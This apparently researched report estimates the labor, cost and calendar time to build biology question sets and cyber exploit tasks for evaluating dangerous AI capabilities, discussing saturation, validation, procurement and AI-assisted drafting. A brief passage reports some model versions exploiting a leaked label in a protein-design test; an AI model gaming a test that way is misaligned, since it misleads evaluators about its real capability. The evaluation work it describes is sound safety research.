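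| c, hours per check | 1, assumed | 2, from Dan and colleagues' review of programming tasks |
| b, human attempts per final item | 3, assumed | 3, assumed |
| t, hours per attempt | 0.5, assumed | 4.5, METR's average for its longer tasks |
| F, fixed hours | 600, assumed | 600, assumed |

### A biology set of 300 questions

If half the drafts are kept, 300 final questions need 600 drafts. At six hours each to write and check, the drafts take 3,600 hours. The human baseline adds 450 hours and fixed work adds 600, for a total of 4,650 hours. That is about 29 person-months, or 15.5 hours per final question. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the set would cost $465,000, close to the middle of the range that the AI Safety Fund offered for biosecurity projects.

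If only a quarter of the drafts survive, the authors have to write 1,200. The labor rises to 8,250 hours, or about 52 person-months, and the cost to $825,000. Even a careful team could end up with this yield if half the drafts pass the validators, but models improve so much during the project that half of those become too easy to be informative.

The four hours per draft is a guess, but one of OpenAI's tests suggests how authors might spend them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each procedure by introducing realistic mistakes into it. The test, TroubleshootingBench, has 52 procedures and 156 questions. If writing up a procedure took six hours and each question took two, the average would be four hours per question. Writing more questions about each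 procedure would lower the average, but the questions would overlap more, so each would reveal less about a model.

A smaller set of 100 questions would take 1,950 hours, or about 12 person-months, on the same assumptions. But a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for 300 questions. One of OpenAI's biology tests has only 60 questions. When its GPT-5.6 models scored slightly lower on that test than the older GPT-5.5, OpenAI thought the difference might be noise.

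### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the 29-person-month biology budget.

| Input | Favorable value | Person-months | Unfavorable value | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.64 | 24 | 0.25 | 52 |
| Writing time per draft | 2 hours | 22 | 8 hours | 44 |
| Time per check | 0.5 hours | 25 | 2 hours | 37 |
| Time per human attempt | 0.25 hours | 28 | 1 hour | 32 |
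| Fixed work | 300 hours | 27 | 1,920 hours | 37 |

Yield and writing time matter most, because writing accounts for about half the labor and a low yield increases both writing and checking. The human baseline matters much less for short questions. A team would therefore probably save more money by rejecting weak ideas before anyone writes them up than by cutting the number of baseliners.

The estimate of 600 hours for fixed work is probably too low. Spread over nine months, it comes to about 15 hours a week, shared among the project manager, the engineers and everyone who works on the threat model and the pilot. Setting the threshold at which a score becomes worrying also takes time. For three new biology tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set preliminary thresholds. The unfavorable value of 1,920 hours would cover two project leaders each working half-time on the evaluation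 for a year.

An organization that builds one test after another can spread some of this work across projects. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025 and expanded its capacity to run several large projects in parallel. A new group would first have to find its experts and write its software.

The set would need about 12 person-months if every input took its favorable value, and about 108 if every input took its unfavorable one. Neither extreme is likely, but errors may not cancel out completely, since a question that is hard to write is probably also slow to check. A reasonable range for 300 demanding questions is perhaps 15 to 70 person-months.

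A trial batch would narrow the range. Writing and checking 30 drafts would take about 180 hours on these assumptions, and the team would then have measured times for both steps. It would learn less about the yield, because if 15 of the 30 drafts survived, the true yield could easily be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

### A cyber set of 40 tasks

Zhu and colleagues do not say how many vulnerabilities they dropped because they could not reproduce them. A yield of 0.8 would mean starting with 50 vulnerabilities to finish with 40.

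Building and checking 50 tasks would take 450 to 1,400 hours. Adding 540 hours for the human baseline and 600 for fixed work brings the total to 1,590 to 2,540 hours, or 10 to 16 person-months. At the midpoint of 14.5 building hours per task, the total is 2,065 hours, or about 13 person-months. That is 52 hours per final task, more than three times the figure for a biology question. Even at the top of the published range, building is less than half of the total.

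CVE-Bench has no human baseline, and adding one could take more work than everything else in the midpoint budget. Three successful attempts at each of its 40 tasks, at METR's rate of nearly nine hours of work per success, would take about 1,080 hours and raise the midpoint total to 16 person-months. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues had many more people attempt each task, which took 175 hours for three tasks. At that rate, a baseline for 40 tasks would take about 2,330 hours, or 14.6 person-months.

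Checking could also take longer than the four hours per task assumed here. If one validator solved each task without seeing the reference exploit and took as long as the builder, the midpoint total would again be about 16 person-months. Given the possibility of slower checking, a longer baseline and more fixed work, the set would realistically take perhaps 10 to 30 person-months.

Some of the work comes after release. For version 2.0 of CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues repaired the scoring and changed how the software builds each environment, which made setup four times faster. They also had the software generate new secrets for each run, in case a model had seen the old ones in training. Users have to do some engineering too. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble adapting the rest to its own systems.

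### From labor to calendar time

For the biology set, calendar time is the time spent writing drafts plus the other stages on the critical path:

weeks = (N/y)w ÷ (authors × hours per author per week) + weeks for the other stages

Thirty authors who can each spare five hours a week provide 150 hours a week. The 600 drafts need 2,400 hours of writing, so the authors finish in 16 weeks. Suppose the other stages take 23 weeks:

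- planning: 4 weeks
- recruitment: 6 weeks
- the last checks and revisions: 3 weeks
- information-hazard and legal review: 4 weeks
- the human baseline: 4 weeks
- the pilot: 2 weeks

The project then takes 39 weeks, or about nine months. Doubling the number of authors to 60 cuts writing to eight weeks and the total to 31, which shortens the project by only about a fifth.

Even this saving requires more validators. Checking 600 drafts takes 1,200 hours, so the team needs 15 validators at five hours a week to keep up with 30 authors, and 30 to keep up with 60. If the team doubles the authors but keeps 15 validators, checking still takes 16 weeks, and the extra authors save almost no time.

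Thirty authors may also be too few, because each would have to spend 80 hours of their spare time writing 20 drafts. SecureBio received only seven or eight virology questions from each expert, and at that rate 600 drafts would need about 80 authors. Other projects have got more from each expert. According to a SecureBio job advertisement, 15 experts wrote the 542 prompts in BioTIER, or about 36 each, but those prompts test refusals and were probably quicker to write than troubleshooting questions.

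With a yield of a quarter, 30 authors would need 32 weeks to write 1,200 drafts, and the whole project would take 55 weeks. Models would also have four more months to improve before the test was ready, which could lower the yield again.

Documented figures for single stages are rare. METR's figure of one to two weeks for running a model on a finished set suggests that piloting a new one takes more than two weeks. Dates for whole projects are easier to find. In a note published with Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, writes that the virologist Jasper Götting joined in the spring of 2024 to co-lead the Virology Capabilities Test. The paper on the test came out in April 2025, so the project took roughly a year. The test may have been ready before the paper, but planning may also have started before Götting arrived.

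If a similar project took 52 weeks rather than the 39 estimated above, and writing still took 16 of them, the other stages would take 36 weeks instead of 23. Doubling the number of authors would then shorten the project by only 15%, to 44 weeks.

For the cyber set, five engineers working 20 hours a week could build 50 tasks in 2.5 weeks at 5 hours each, or in 12 weeks at 24 hours each. If we also assume that the other stages took 17 weeks, the total would be about 20 to 29 weeks. A nearly fivefold difference in building hours would therefore change the calendar time by less than 10 weeks. The documented cases are consistent with this estimate but do little to narrow it. CVE-Bench, which had no human baseline, took at most nine months, and AISI spent five months on a single simulated network.

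Seven to thirteen months is a reasonable allowance for the biology set, and five to nine for the cyber set.

### How long tests stay useful

A test is useful for ruling out a danger only while models can still fail it. After that, it can still show which of two models is better until it is saturated.

CVE-Bench seems to have gone from very hard to nearly saturated in 11 months. In March 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that agents using GPT-4o solved up to 13% of the tasks without a description of the vulnerability and up to 25% with one. (The paper's introduction instead attributes the 13% to agents that had the description.) In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% without the description.

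These scores are not directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, while OpenAI measured how often a single attempt succeeded, so the newer model faced a stricter standard. But OpenAI left out six tasks. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six, its score would have been about 77%.

OpenAI also used version 1.0, whose scoring faults could have affected up to 18 tasks. If the model had failed the six missing tasks and all its passes on those 18 were undeserved, its true score would be about 32%. This is very unlikely, because a strong model would probably have solved some of the 18 properly. The 2025 scores also came from a version with the same faults. The improvement is therefore almost certainly real, although 90% is probably somewhat too high.

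The software around the model also affects how many tasks it solves. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one agent solved 2.5% of the tasks that came with a description when given five attempts at each, while other agents using the same GPT-4o model did much better. Some of the improvement since then may come from better agents rather than better models.

CVE-Bench is still hard for weaker models. Fan and colleagues found that four openly available models solved 13% to 18% of the tasks in version 2.1 in a single attempt without a description. The best of their self-revising agents reached 37.5%, with up to 16 runs per task. It is unclear how much of the difference from OpenAI's result comes from weaker models and how much from stricter scoring. Running GPT-5.3-Codex on version 2.1 would help settle this. A test that is too easy for leading models may still help the developer of a weaker model rule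 out a risk.

Models may have passed ABC-Bench's human baseline before anyone measured that baseline. All eight models in Liu and colleagues' June 2026 paper beat the median expert. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, date from May 2025, when Anthropic was already using the tasks. Some newer models got perfect scores on the DNA-design and robot tasks, which rely on well-documented methods. Scores on the withheld task still varied, from 0.39 to 0.78, among the models that attempted it, but three models refused it every time.

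Even a test that is hard enough can be uninformative if the model refuses to answer. For some of its newest biology tests, OpenAI also runs a version of the model that does not refuse. Outside groups need the developer's help to do the same.

Capture-the-flag challenges have become easy even faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI later picked 63 harder challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. By July, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. Developers can quickly choose tasks that today's model fails, but the next model may solve nearly all of them.

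| Test | Starting point | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges | 27% in August 2025 | 76% in November 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI's 63 harder challenges | Rarely solved by a model from February 2026 | 96.7% in July 2026 | 5 months |
| Two of OpenAI's protein and DNA design tests | In use by April 2026 | Retired in September 2026 because of limitations | 5 to 7 months |
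| CVE-Bench | At most 13% in March 2025 | 90% in February 2026 | 11 months |
| ABC-Bench | In use by May 2025 | Perfect scores on two of three tasks by June 2026 | 13 months |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Published in April 2025 | 56% in September 2026, not saturated | At least 17 months |

The design tests were already in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 but not in the February card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI retired them before models reached its thresholds. In the protein test, models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. A label in the test environment revealed that only one would, and some versions of the model detected this. Better checking might have kept this test usable for longer.

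A test can stop being informative well before scores reach 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspected that the test was saturated. By September, OpenAI was considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and the 60-question test. When better models stop scoring higher, the remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. In that case, the hours spent on validation help determine how long the test stays informative.

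Written biology tests have generally lasted longer than cyber tasks. Ho and Berg found that models were below the expert baselines on most public biology sets in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which the company was using by April 2025, is still hard. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on it, below the 54% threshold that the company based on the performance of strong human experts.

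But writing harder questions no longer keeps human experts' scores above the models'. SecureBio built World-Class Bio to detect when a model could substitute for a scientist with rare expertise. Mueller reports that experts score under 15% on it, while OpenAI reports 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, which has a public dashboard of more than a dozen measures, says that leading models have surpassed its human-expert baselines. A test like this can still show whether models are improving, but not whether they remain below expert level.

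### Replacing a test before it wears out

Recent tests have often lasted about as long as they took to build. Suppose each test takes nine months to build. To avoid a gap, the team has to start on the successor within two months of finishing the first test if that test lasts 11 months, and four months before finishing it if it lasts only five. This is hard to do. In July 2026, Mueller described SecureBio's successor to the virology test as "soon to be released", 15 months after the paper on the first test.

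If a test set takes 29 person-months to build and lasts 11 months, keeping it current requires about 32 person-months of labor a year. If it lasts five months, keeping it current requires about 70, or nearly six people working full time. A developer that wants separate tests for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would need several such teams.

Replacing part of a set at a time takes less labor than replacing all of it. In the biology budget, each extra final question takes 13.5 hours, including its share of failed drafts and the human baseline. Replacing 75 of the 300 questions would take about 1,010 hours, or 6.3 person-months, if little of the fixed work had to be repeated. OpenAI updated its simulated networks this way in February 2026, when it added four scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of them immediately. OpenAI also ran some older models on the new scenarios, which is necessary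 for a fair comparison when the contents of a test change.

This only works while experts can write questions that models fail. Donoughe argues that once models outperform the best scientists, experts will no longer be able to supply the correct answers. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments instead. OpenAI's three newest biology tests do this, using unpublished measurements from outside laboratories. This approach replaces the work of writing an answer key with the work of running an experiment. One of the datasets came from 30 days of daily measurements, and a team that had to commission a similar experiment would have to wait 30 days for the data however many people it hired.

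## Why more money does not bring proportionate speed

Extra money speeds up work when many people can do it, start soon and work separately. Several stages of building a hazard evaluation fail at least one of these conditions. For example, hiring more people cannot shorten 30 days of measurements. Few delays are that rigid, but in the estimate for a 300-question biology test, doubling the number of authors still shortened the project by only about a fifth.

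### Few specialists with little spare time

Suppose only 12 people know a group of viruses well enough to judge a difficult question about it, and four of them agree to help for five hours a week. A hundred hours of work will take them five weeks. No amount of money can add to those 12 this year, but doubling the pay might attract two more of them, which would cut the time to a little over three weeks.

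Funders also compete for the same people. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations. The consortium for that work also includes Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that worked on Amazon's planning exercise. SecureBio had earlier won a similar contract from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When governments and companies hire from the same few organizations, part of any extra budget probably raises pay or moves specialists from one test to another.

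The best remedy is to buy larger blocks of each person's time. If the four virologists could work 20 hours a week instead of five, they would finish in just over a week. A higher fee per question does less, because it doesn't free anyone from teaching or running a laboratory. The project has to pay the specialist's employer to release them temporarily, and a university may need several months' notice to find a replacement.

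### Many authors, too few checks

Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert academic knowledge, illustrates what a prize can and can't speed up. The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran it. On September 16, 2024, Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. The deadline was November 1, less than seven weeks later, although some people had sent in questions before the announcement. The paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), appeared in January, four months after the call.

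The organizers barred questions on virology, cyberweapons, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An open call on those subjects would invite strangers to send in dangerous material, so a hazard evaluation could not copy the method unchanged.

The prize did attract question writers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and over 70,000 trial questions. If each question took 15 minutes to write, the total was 17,500 hours, or 109 person-months. This work fit into a few months because contributors could write their questions in parallel. The first release had 3,000 questions, about three per contributor, so the volume came from many people rather than from long hours by a few.

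Contributors were drawn by credit as well as cash. At most 550 questions could win money, so most accepted questions brought their writers only credit. Builders of a secret test may find it harder to offer that credit, because contributors can't show their questions to colleagues.

Checking the questions was harder to scale up. The organizers first tested each submission on leading AI models, then sent expert reviewers about 13,000 questions that the models had failed. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. At five minutes each, reading all 13,000 once would take about 1,080 hours, or 6.8 person-months. If two specialists had each spent an hour on every one of the 3,000 questions in the first release, the work would have taken 37.5 person-months. At $100 an hour, it would have cost $600,000, more than the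 whole prize fund.

Keeping only the questions that models failed also raised the share with wrong answers. A model that answers correctly will still appear to fail if the author's answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers, and the models "failed" all of them. Those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers. Builders of hazard evaluations face the same problem when they discard questions that today's models can answer.

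Later audits found many faults, though they used different standards. Phan and colleagues had students work through samples of the questions and estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. They put the rate at about 18% in a review limited to biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, which develops AI for science, used human review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers against the published literature. It found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

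Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety also paid the public to report serious errors, in a program that ended on March 21, 2025. The set later shrank from 3,000 to 2,500 questions. Even so, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted only 668 of the 2,500 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect a model's score, so these figures do not mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 59% of the answers valid and 38% wrong. They used AI models' answers as evidence during the review, so reviewers may have looked harder at answers that differed from the models' and missed errors that the models shared.

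The faults had still made GPT-5.2 look much weaker than it was. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, and from 33% to 43% across the whole text-only set.

Validators seem to be harder to find than authors. Zhai and colleagues had two outside teams propose repairs and their own experts choose between them, but they could not settle 689 questions. They labeled each with the kind of specialist who might be able to. Authors are easier to find because they can write about a subject they already know, whereas a validator has to know the subject the author happened to choose.

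A team should therefore recruit validators first and accept only as many drafts as those validators can check. Authors can help by checking questions from other organizations, and paying more for checking than for writing would encourage them to.

### Training authors, and METR's bounty

Writing a good test question takes more than knowing the subject well. In preparing Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for models, so it strongly encouraged question writers to have at least five years' experience in a technical job or to be doctoral students or above. Later audits still found many faults in the questions.

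Some faults are easier to prevent than others. In chemistry, Zhai and colleagues attributed 57% of wording faults in questions to notation or terms that distorted the meaning. A careful editor with a style guide could probably catch many of these. In biology and medicine, the most common wording fault was a false factual premise, which takes another specialist to notice.

Writing agentic tasks requires more training because the author also has to learn the testing software. METR paid outsiders for tasks to try to make up for its own staff's limited time. Its terms, published in early 2024, offered a 10% chance of $200 for an idea that METR developed further, and $200 for a detailed specification. For a working, tested task, METR offered three times the cost of hiring a person to complete it, plus a possible 50% bonus. If the task would take an engineer 10 hours at $100 an hour, its author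 could earn $3,000 to $4,500.

METR later set the base rate at $300 for each hour a professional would need for a task, and it paid out over $100,000. At the base rate, $100,000 would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks, or 22 if every task earned the full bonus. The number of tasks it bought is unclear because some of the money may have gone to specifications and ideas.

METR identified quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing tasks and expected it to take a large share of the labor. According to METR's *Quality Assurance*, a second person with no special knowledge of the solution usually had to attempt a task before METR would pay for it. Task authors also had to write a solution guide and a scoring rubric, and supply at least five sample results of different quality.

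On a ten-hour task worth $3,000, a tester paid $100 an hour would receive $1,000. At the same rate, the remaining $2,000 would cover 20 hours of the author's time, including learning the software, building the task, documenting it and fixing any problems the tester found. An experienced author might finish in that time, but someone building a first task could easily take longer.

METR stopped taking new submissions to its task bounty on November 18, 2024, according to the *Introduction* to its task guide. It gave no reason in *Pausing the Bounty*, but it invited people to build tasks as contractors instead. Contracting is probably better for complex tasks, because a contractor who builds ten tasks has to learn the software only once, and METR can correct mistakes in the first task before they appear in the other nine. The bounty may have helped with this change, since METR had also used it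 to find people to hire.

Money did not solve METR's shortage of time for building tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that creating good tasks from scratch is very expensive, and that the team made as few as it could while keeping the results acceptably precise. He would have liked 170 good private tasks, but there was "simply not enough time to construct them."

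METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a later expansion of its task set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31. The following month, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the larger set as already nearly saturated.

Longer tasks also slow down quality assurance. A 40-hour task takes one tester a full working week, and paying the tester more won't shorten it. METR allowed a quicker check for such tasks, in which the tester explores the files, describes an approach and gets hints or partial solutions. This check can reveal unclear instructions and missing resources, but it gives the team only an estimate of how long the whole task would take.

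The most useful remedy for slow training is to keep the same authors from one project to the next. If each author needs eight hours of instruction and practice, 30 authors for the biology set would need 240 hours, and the 80 authors required at SecureBio's rate of questions per person would need 640. The additional 400 hours, or 2.5 person-months, would produce no questions, and they don't include the instructors' time.

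### Clearance and controlled handling

Government security clearances often take months because investigators must check a person's background before anyone can share classified material with them. A project can't avoid this wait by paying an expert reviewer more. Some specialists will never be eligible, for instance because of their nationality, so a team may have to replace its best candidate with someone who knows the subject less well.

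How long clearances take matters less than when the team applies for them. In the biology estimate, planning, recruitment and writing take 26 weeks. If clearances also took 26 weeks and only the final reviewers needed them, applying on the first day would add no time, while applying after the writing was finished would add six months. But to apply on the first day, the team would already have to know who the reviewers would be.

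Even unclassified tests need careful handling. METR told outside authors to keep their tasks off the public web and to avoid AI assistants whose developers might train on them. The contributor who wrote about METR's tasks pointed out that METR would have struggled to detect or prevent a leak. That level of trust may be acceptable for a programming exercise, but for a sensitive biology question a team would want stronger controls, such as a private writing system and a record of who opened each item.

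Security controls slow people down in small ways every day. If a specialist has to travel to a secure room to review questions, they can no longer do it in a spare half hour between meetings. Ten half-hour sessions with an hour's travel each would take 15 hours and produce five hours of reviewing, less than the specialist would get done in one full day there.

The best way to limit these delays is to divide the work by sensitivity. Most authors can write about harmless stand-ins or published research, while a small cleared group handles the few items that need more sensitive material. The information-hazard review must still cover the whole set, so the cleared group should be involved from the beginning, before authors spend weeks on a subject it will later reject.

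### Contracts and procurement

A public body usually has to write a specification, invite bids, compare them and sign a contract before work can start. The European Commission's tender for technical help with AI safety is an example of this process. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8 million and the lot for offensive cyber capabilities at €2 million.

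BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported on July 17 that the tender was open, with bids due on August 25. SecureBio announced its selection on February 3, 2026, 201 days after that report and 162 days after the deadline. The Commission may have told the winners earlier, but it had also prepared the tender before July, so the full process probably took longer than 201 days.

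At €100 an hour, €1.8 million would pay for about 112 person-months, nearly four times the labor in the biology estimate. But the contract has to cover much more than one set of questions. The safety research organization that leads the winning group lists threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models among the deliverables in its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

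If the first biology set then took the 39 weeks estimated earlier, it would be ready in early November 2026, almost 16 months after the call opened. CVE-Bench went from very hard to nearly saturated in 11 months. A buyer who specified the exact questions or difficulty at the start could therefore receive a test designed for models that developers had already replaced.

A larger budget can even lengthen this stage, because public bodies generally have to hold a more formal competition for a larger contract. The rules exist partly to keep competition fair and to prevent officials from giving public money to friends. A better remedy is a framework contract, in which the buyer holds one competition to choose suppliers and then orders separate pieces of work from them. The buyer should pay for people's time and a regular supply of new items, and settle the details of each test when ordering it.

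Private developers can move faster, but they still have to agree on confidentiality, ownership of the questions and the right to publish. A team with 30 authors at 30 universities may have to negotiate with many legal departments. A standard contract helps, as does working through one organization that already employs the authors or has agreements with them.

### Work that does not divide

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law, although Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 10 to 45.

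An example shows why the timing matters. Suppose four experienced engineers have eight weeks of work left on a set of cyber tasks. They bring in four more engineers and spend half their time training them for four weeks, during which the newcomers complete nothing. The original team does two weeks' worth of its usual work in that time. The enlarged team then finishes the other six weeks' worth in three, so the project takes seven weeks instead of eight.

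If the original team had only four weeks of work left, the same decision would delay the project. After four weeks of training, there would still be two weeks of work left at the original team's pace, which the enlarged team would finish in one. The project would take five weeks instead of four. On these assumptions, adding people saves time only if more than six weeks of work remain, not counting the time needed to recruit them.

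Agreeing on a threat model is especially hard to speed up by adding people. The ten experts who criticized the plan for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark all commented on the same list of tasks. Twenty experts might have noticed more omissions, but they would also have raised more objections to resolve. Designing a scoring system is similarly hard to speed up, because every later task depends on the same definitions of success.

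Writing separate questions is easier to divide among many people. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam didn't need to know each other, and one person's late question did not hold up anyone else's. Reproducing separate software vulnerabilities, as for CVE-Bench, also divides fairly well. Brooks's law applies to this work mainly through training newcomers and checking their work, which take up the time of the same few experienced people.

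Some stages also depend on the results of earlier ones. The European tender, reproduced on the procurement website AuftragSelect as *artificial intelligence act*, begins with workshops to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, which then inform the work on evaluations. If a team wrote all its questions before the workshops, many might test the wrong skills.

But the stages can overlap, and spending more to overlap them does save time. Suppose the 30 biology authors start writing two weeks before the threat model is final. At a combined 150 hours a week, they will finish about 75 drafts. If a third turn out to be irrelevant, the team will have wasted 100 hours of work, worth $10,000 at $100 an hour, to finish two weeks sooner. This is probably worthwhile for the parts of the threat model that nobody disputes. It makes less sense for an agentic task that takes weeks to build and may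 need a different scoring system.

### Paying before the need arises

Most of these delays are long because projects start from nothing. A developer or government could keep a panel of authors, validators and baseliners with signed contracts and any clearances already in place. It could pay them a retainer to reserve some of their time, and ask them to write questions in advance. A new test would then not necessarily take nine months.

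The table applies these arrangements to the biology estimate. All the shorter times are assumptions.

| Stage | Starting from nothing | With a standing panel | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | The team updates an existing threat model |
| Recruitment | 6 weeks | 1 week | The specialists have already agreed to take part |
| Writing | 16 weeks | 8 weeks | Retainers secure 10 hours a week from each author instead of five |
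| Last checks and revisions | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | None |
| Information-hazard and legal review | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | Cleared reviewers and lawyers read the questions in batches |
| Human baseline | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Baseliners are available immediately |
| Pilot | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
| Total | 39 weeks | 21 weeks | |

The project would take a little over half as long, provided the validators also doubled their hours. The saving would be greater for a public body. If contracting took 29 weeks, as it did for the European contract, the project would last 68 weeks from the call for bids. With a framework contract that let the buyer place an order in four weeks, it would last 25 weeks.

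Keeping experts on retainer does not remove the labor, and it moves some of the cost earlier. Paying 30 authors and 15 validators for five hours a month would buy 2,700 hours a year, or about 17 person-months, for $270,000 at $100 an hour. If they spent that time writing and checking questions at the rates assumed earlier, they would draft 450 questions and keep 225, not counting work on the human baseline. The retainer would therefore pay for most of another 300-question set and keep the panel in practice.

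A reserve of finished questions would shorten the wait even more. If models saturated part of a test, the team could replace that part from the reserve after a short pilot. Humanity's Last Exam kept a small private set to catch models that had memorized the public questions. A hazard evaluation could hold back a larger share and release it in stages.

But reserve questions become easier for newer models even if nobody sees them. If a test stays useful for 11 months after it is written, a question that spends six of those months in reserve has only five left. The team has to keep testing new models on the reserve and replacing the questions those models can answer. A reserve meant to last three to six months is probably more sensible than one meant to last for years.

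A standing panel also has weaknesses that money will not fix. If the same people write and check every test, they may repeat the same mistakes, so some members should change each year. If a new threat involves a field the organizers did not expect to need, the team will have to recruit again and perhaps wait for clearances.

Even the best-prepared team faces several other delays. Experts need time to agree on an unfamiliar threat, and the last part of the information-hazard review can't begin until the test set is nearly finished. A person attempting a 40-hour task still needs 40 hours. The team also can't pilot its questions on a new model until the developer provides access, which may be only shortly before release.

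## How far AI drafting and grading save expert time

AI models can now draft questions, build the software for agentic tasks, check items for inconsistencies and grade answers. They save the most expert time when something outside the model can confirm the result, such as a published paper or a running program. People still have to judge whether an item matters to a real threat, confirm facts that nobody has published, and decide whether to release a test.

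### Drafting questions from published sources

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), published in October, is a general bioinformatics test rather than a hazard evaluation, but it requires similar specialists. AI agents drafted and reviewed its tasks before human experts edited them. Each of the 97 tasks gives a model a real biological dataset and a series of linked analyses to run on it, for a total of 662 analyses.

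Human experts first chose published studies and their datasets. One AI agent drafted tasks from them, using the studies' reported results as the answers. A second agent checked that each study supported its task and that nothing gave the answer away. It could send a draft back for up to three rounds of revision and rejected any that still had faults. After automatic format checks, experts with graduate-level training in computational biology edited or rejected the remaining tasks.

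Shaked and Nagisetty report neither the experts' hours nor the share of drafts they rejected, so the labor per accepted task is unknown. If one expert spent ten minutes on each of the 662 analyses, the review would have taken 110 hours, or 0.7 person-months, not counting rejected drafts or the search for suitable studies.

OmicsBench's tasks are hard for current models. The best one averaged 0.57 out of 1 when it got no feedback on its answers. Some of the difficulty may come from unclear instructions, though, because the most common failure was to submit far more or far fewer results than the task required. Shaked and Nagisetty attribute this failure to the agents' habits, and they may be right. But experts who audited BioEVAL's hardest questions often blamed ambiguous wording, and OmicsBench has no human baseline to help separate the two explanations.

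An older project, *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), divided the work in much the same way. Experts extracted key facts about laboratory safety from textbooks and official guidance. GPT-4o turned these into 632 text-only multiple-choice questions and replaced the easy wrong options with more tempting ones. At least two experts then compared every question with its source. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. If each check took five minutes, 1,264 checks (two per question) would take about 105 hours, again about 0.7 person-months.

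Both projects took their answers from published sources, and questions of that kind were already the quickest to write. WMDP's budget implied perhaps 19 minutes of writing per question, which is the most a drafting tool could save. A virology troubleshooting question might take four hours. A model can't supply the laboratory experience needed to write one, but it could turn rough notes into a clear question and suggest wrong answer options, which might save an hour or two.

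### Building cyber tasks

Agents can take over more of the work in cybersecurity, because a team can run the software to see whether an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that adding a task to BountyBench requires an exploit and a patch, which the benchmark also asks models to produce. With up to three attempts, the best agents exploited 67.5% of the flaws and patched 90%. However, the human team had already installed each system and written the checks. Zhang and colleagues thought the main difficulty in automating the rest would be verifying that the new tasks were sound and useful.

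In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to turn public vulnerability listings into complete repair tasks, each with working software, tests and a reference solution. The agents took 48 minutes per task on average, compared with the 5 to 24 expert hours that Zhu and colleagues reported for CVE-Bench. The agent that built the software environment could not see the tests, so it could not tailor the environment to pass them. On 215 vulnerabilities that experts had already made into tasks, 95% of the agents' repairs passed the experts' tests.

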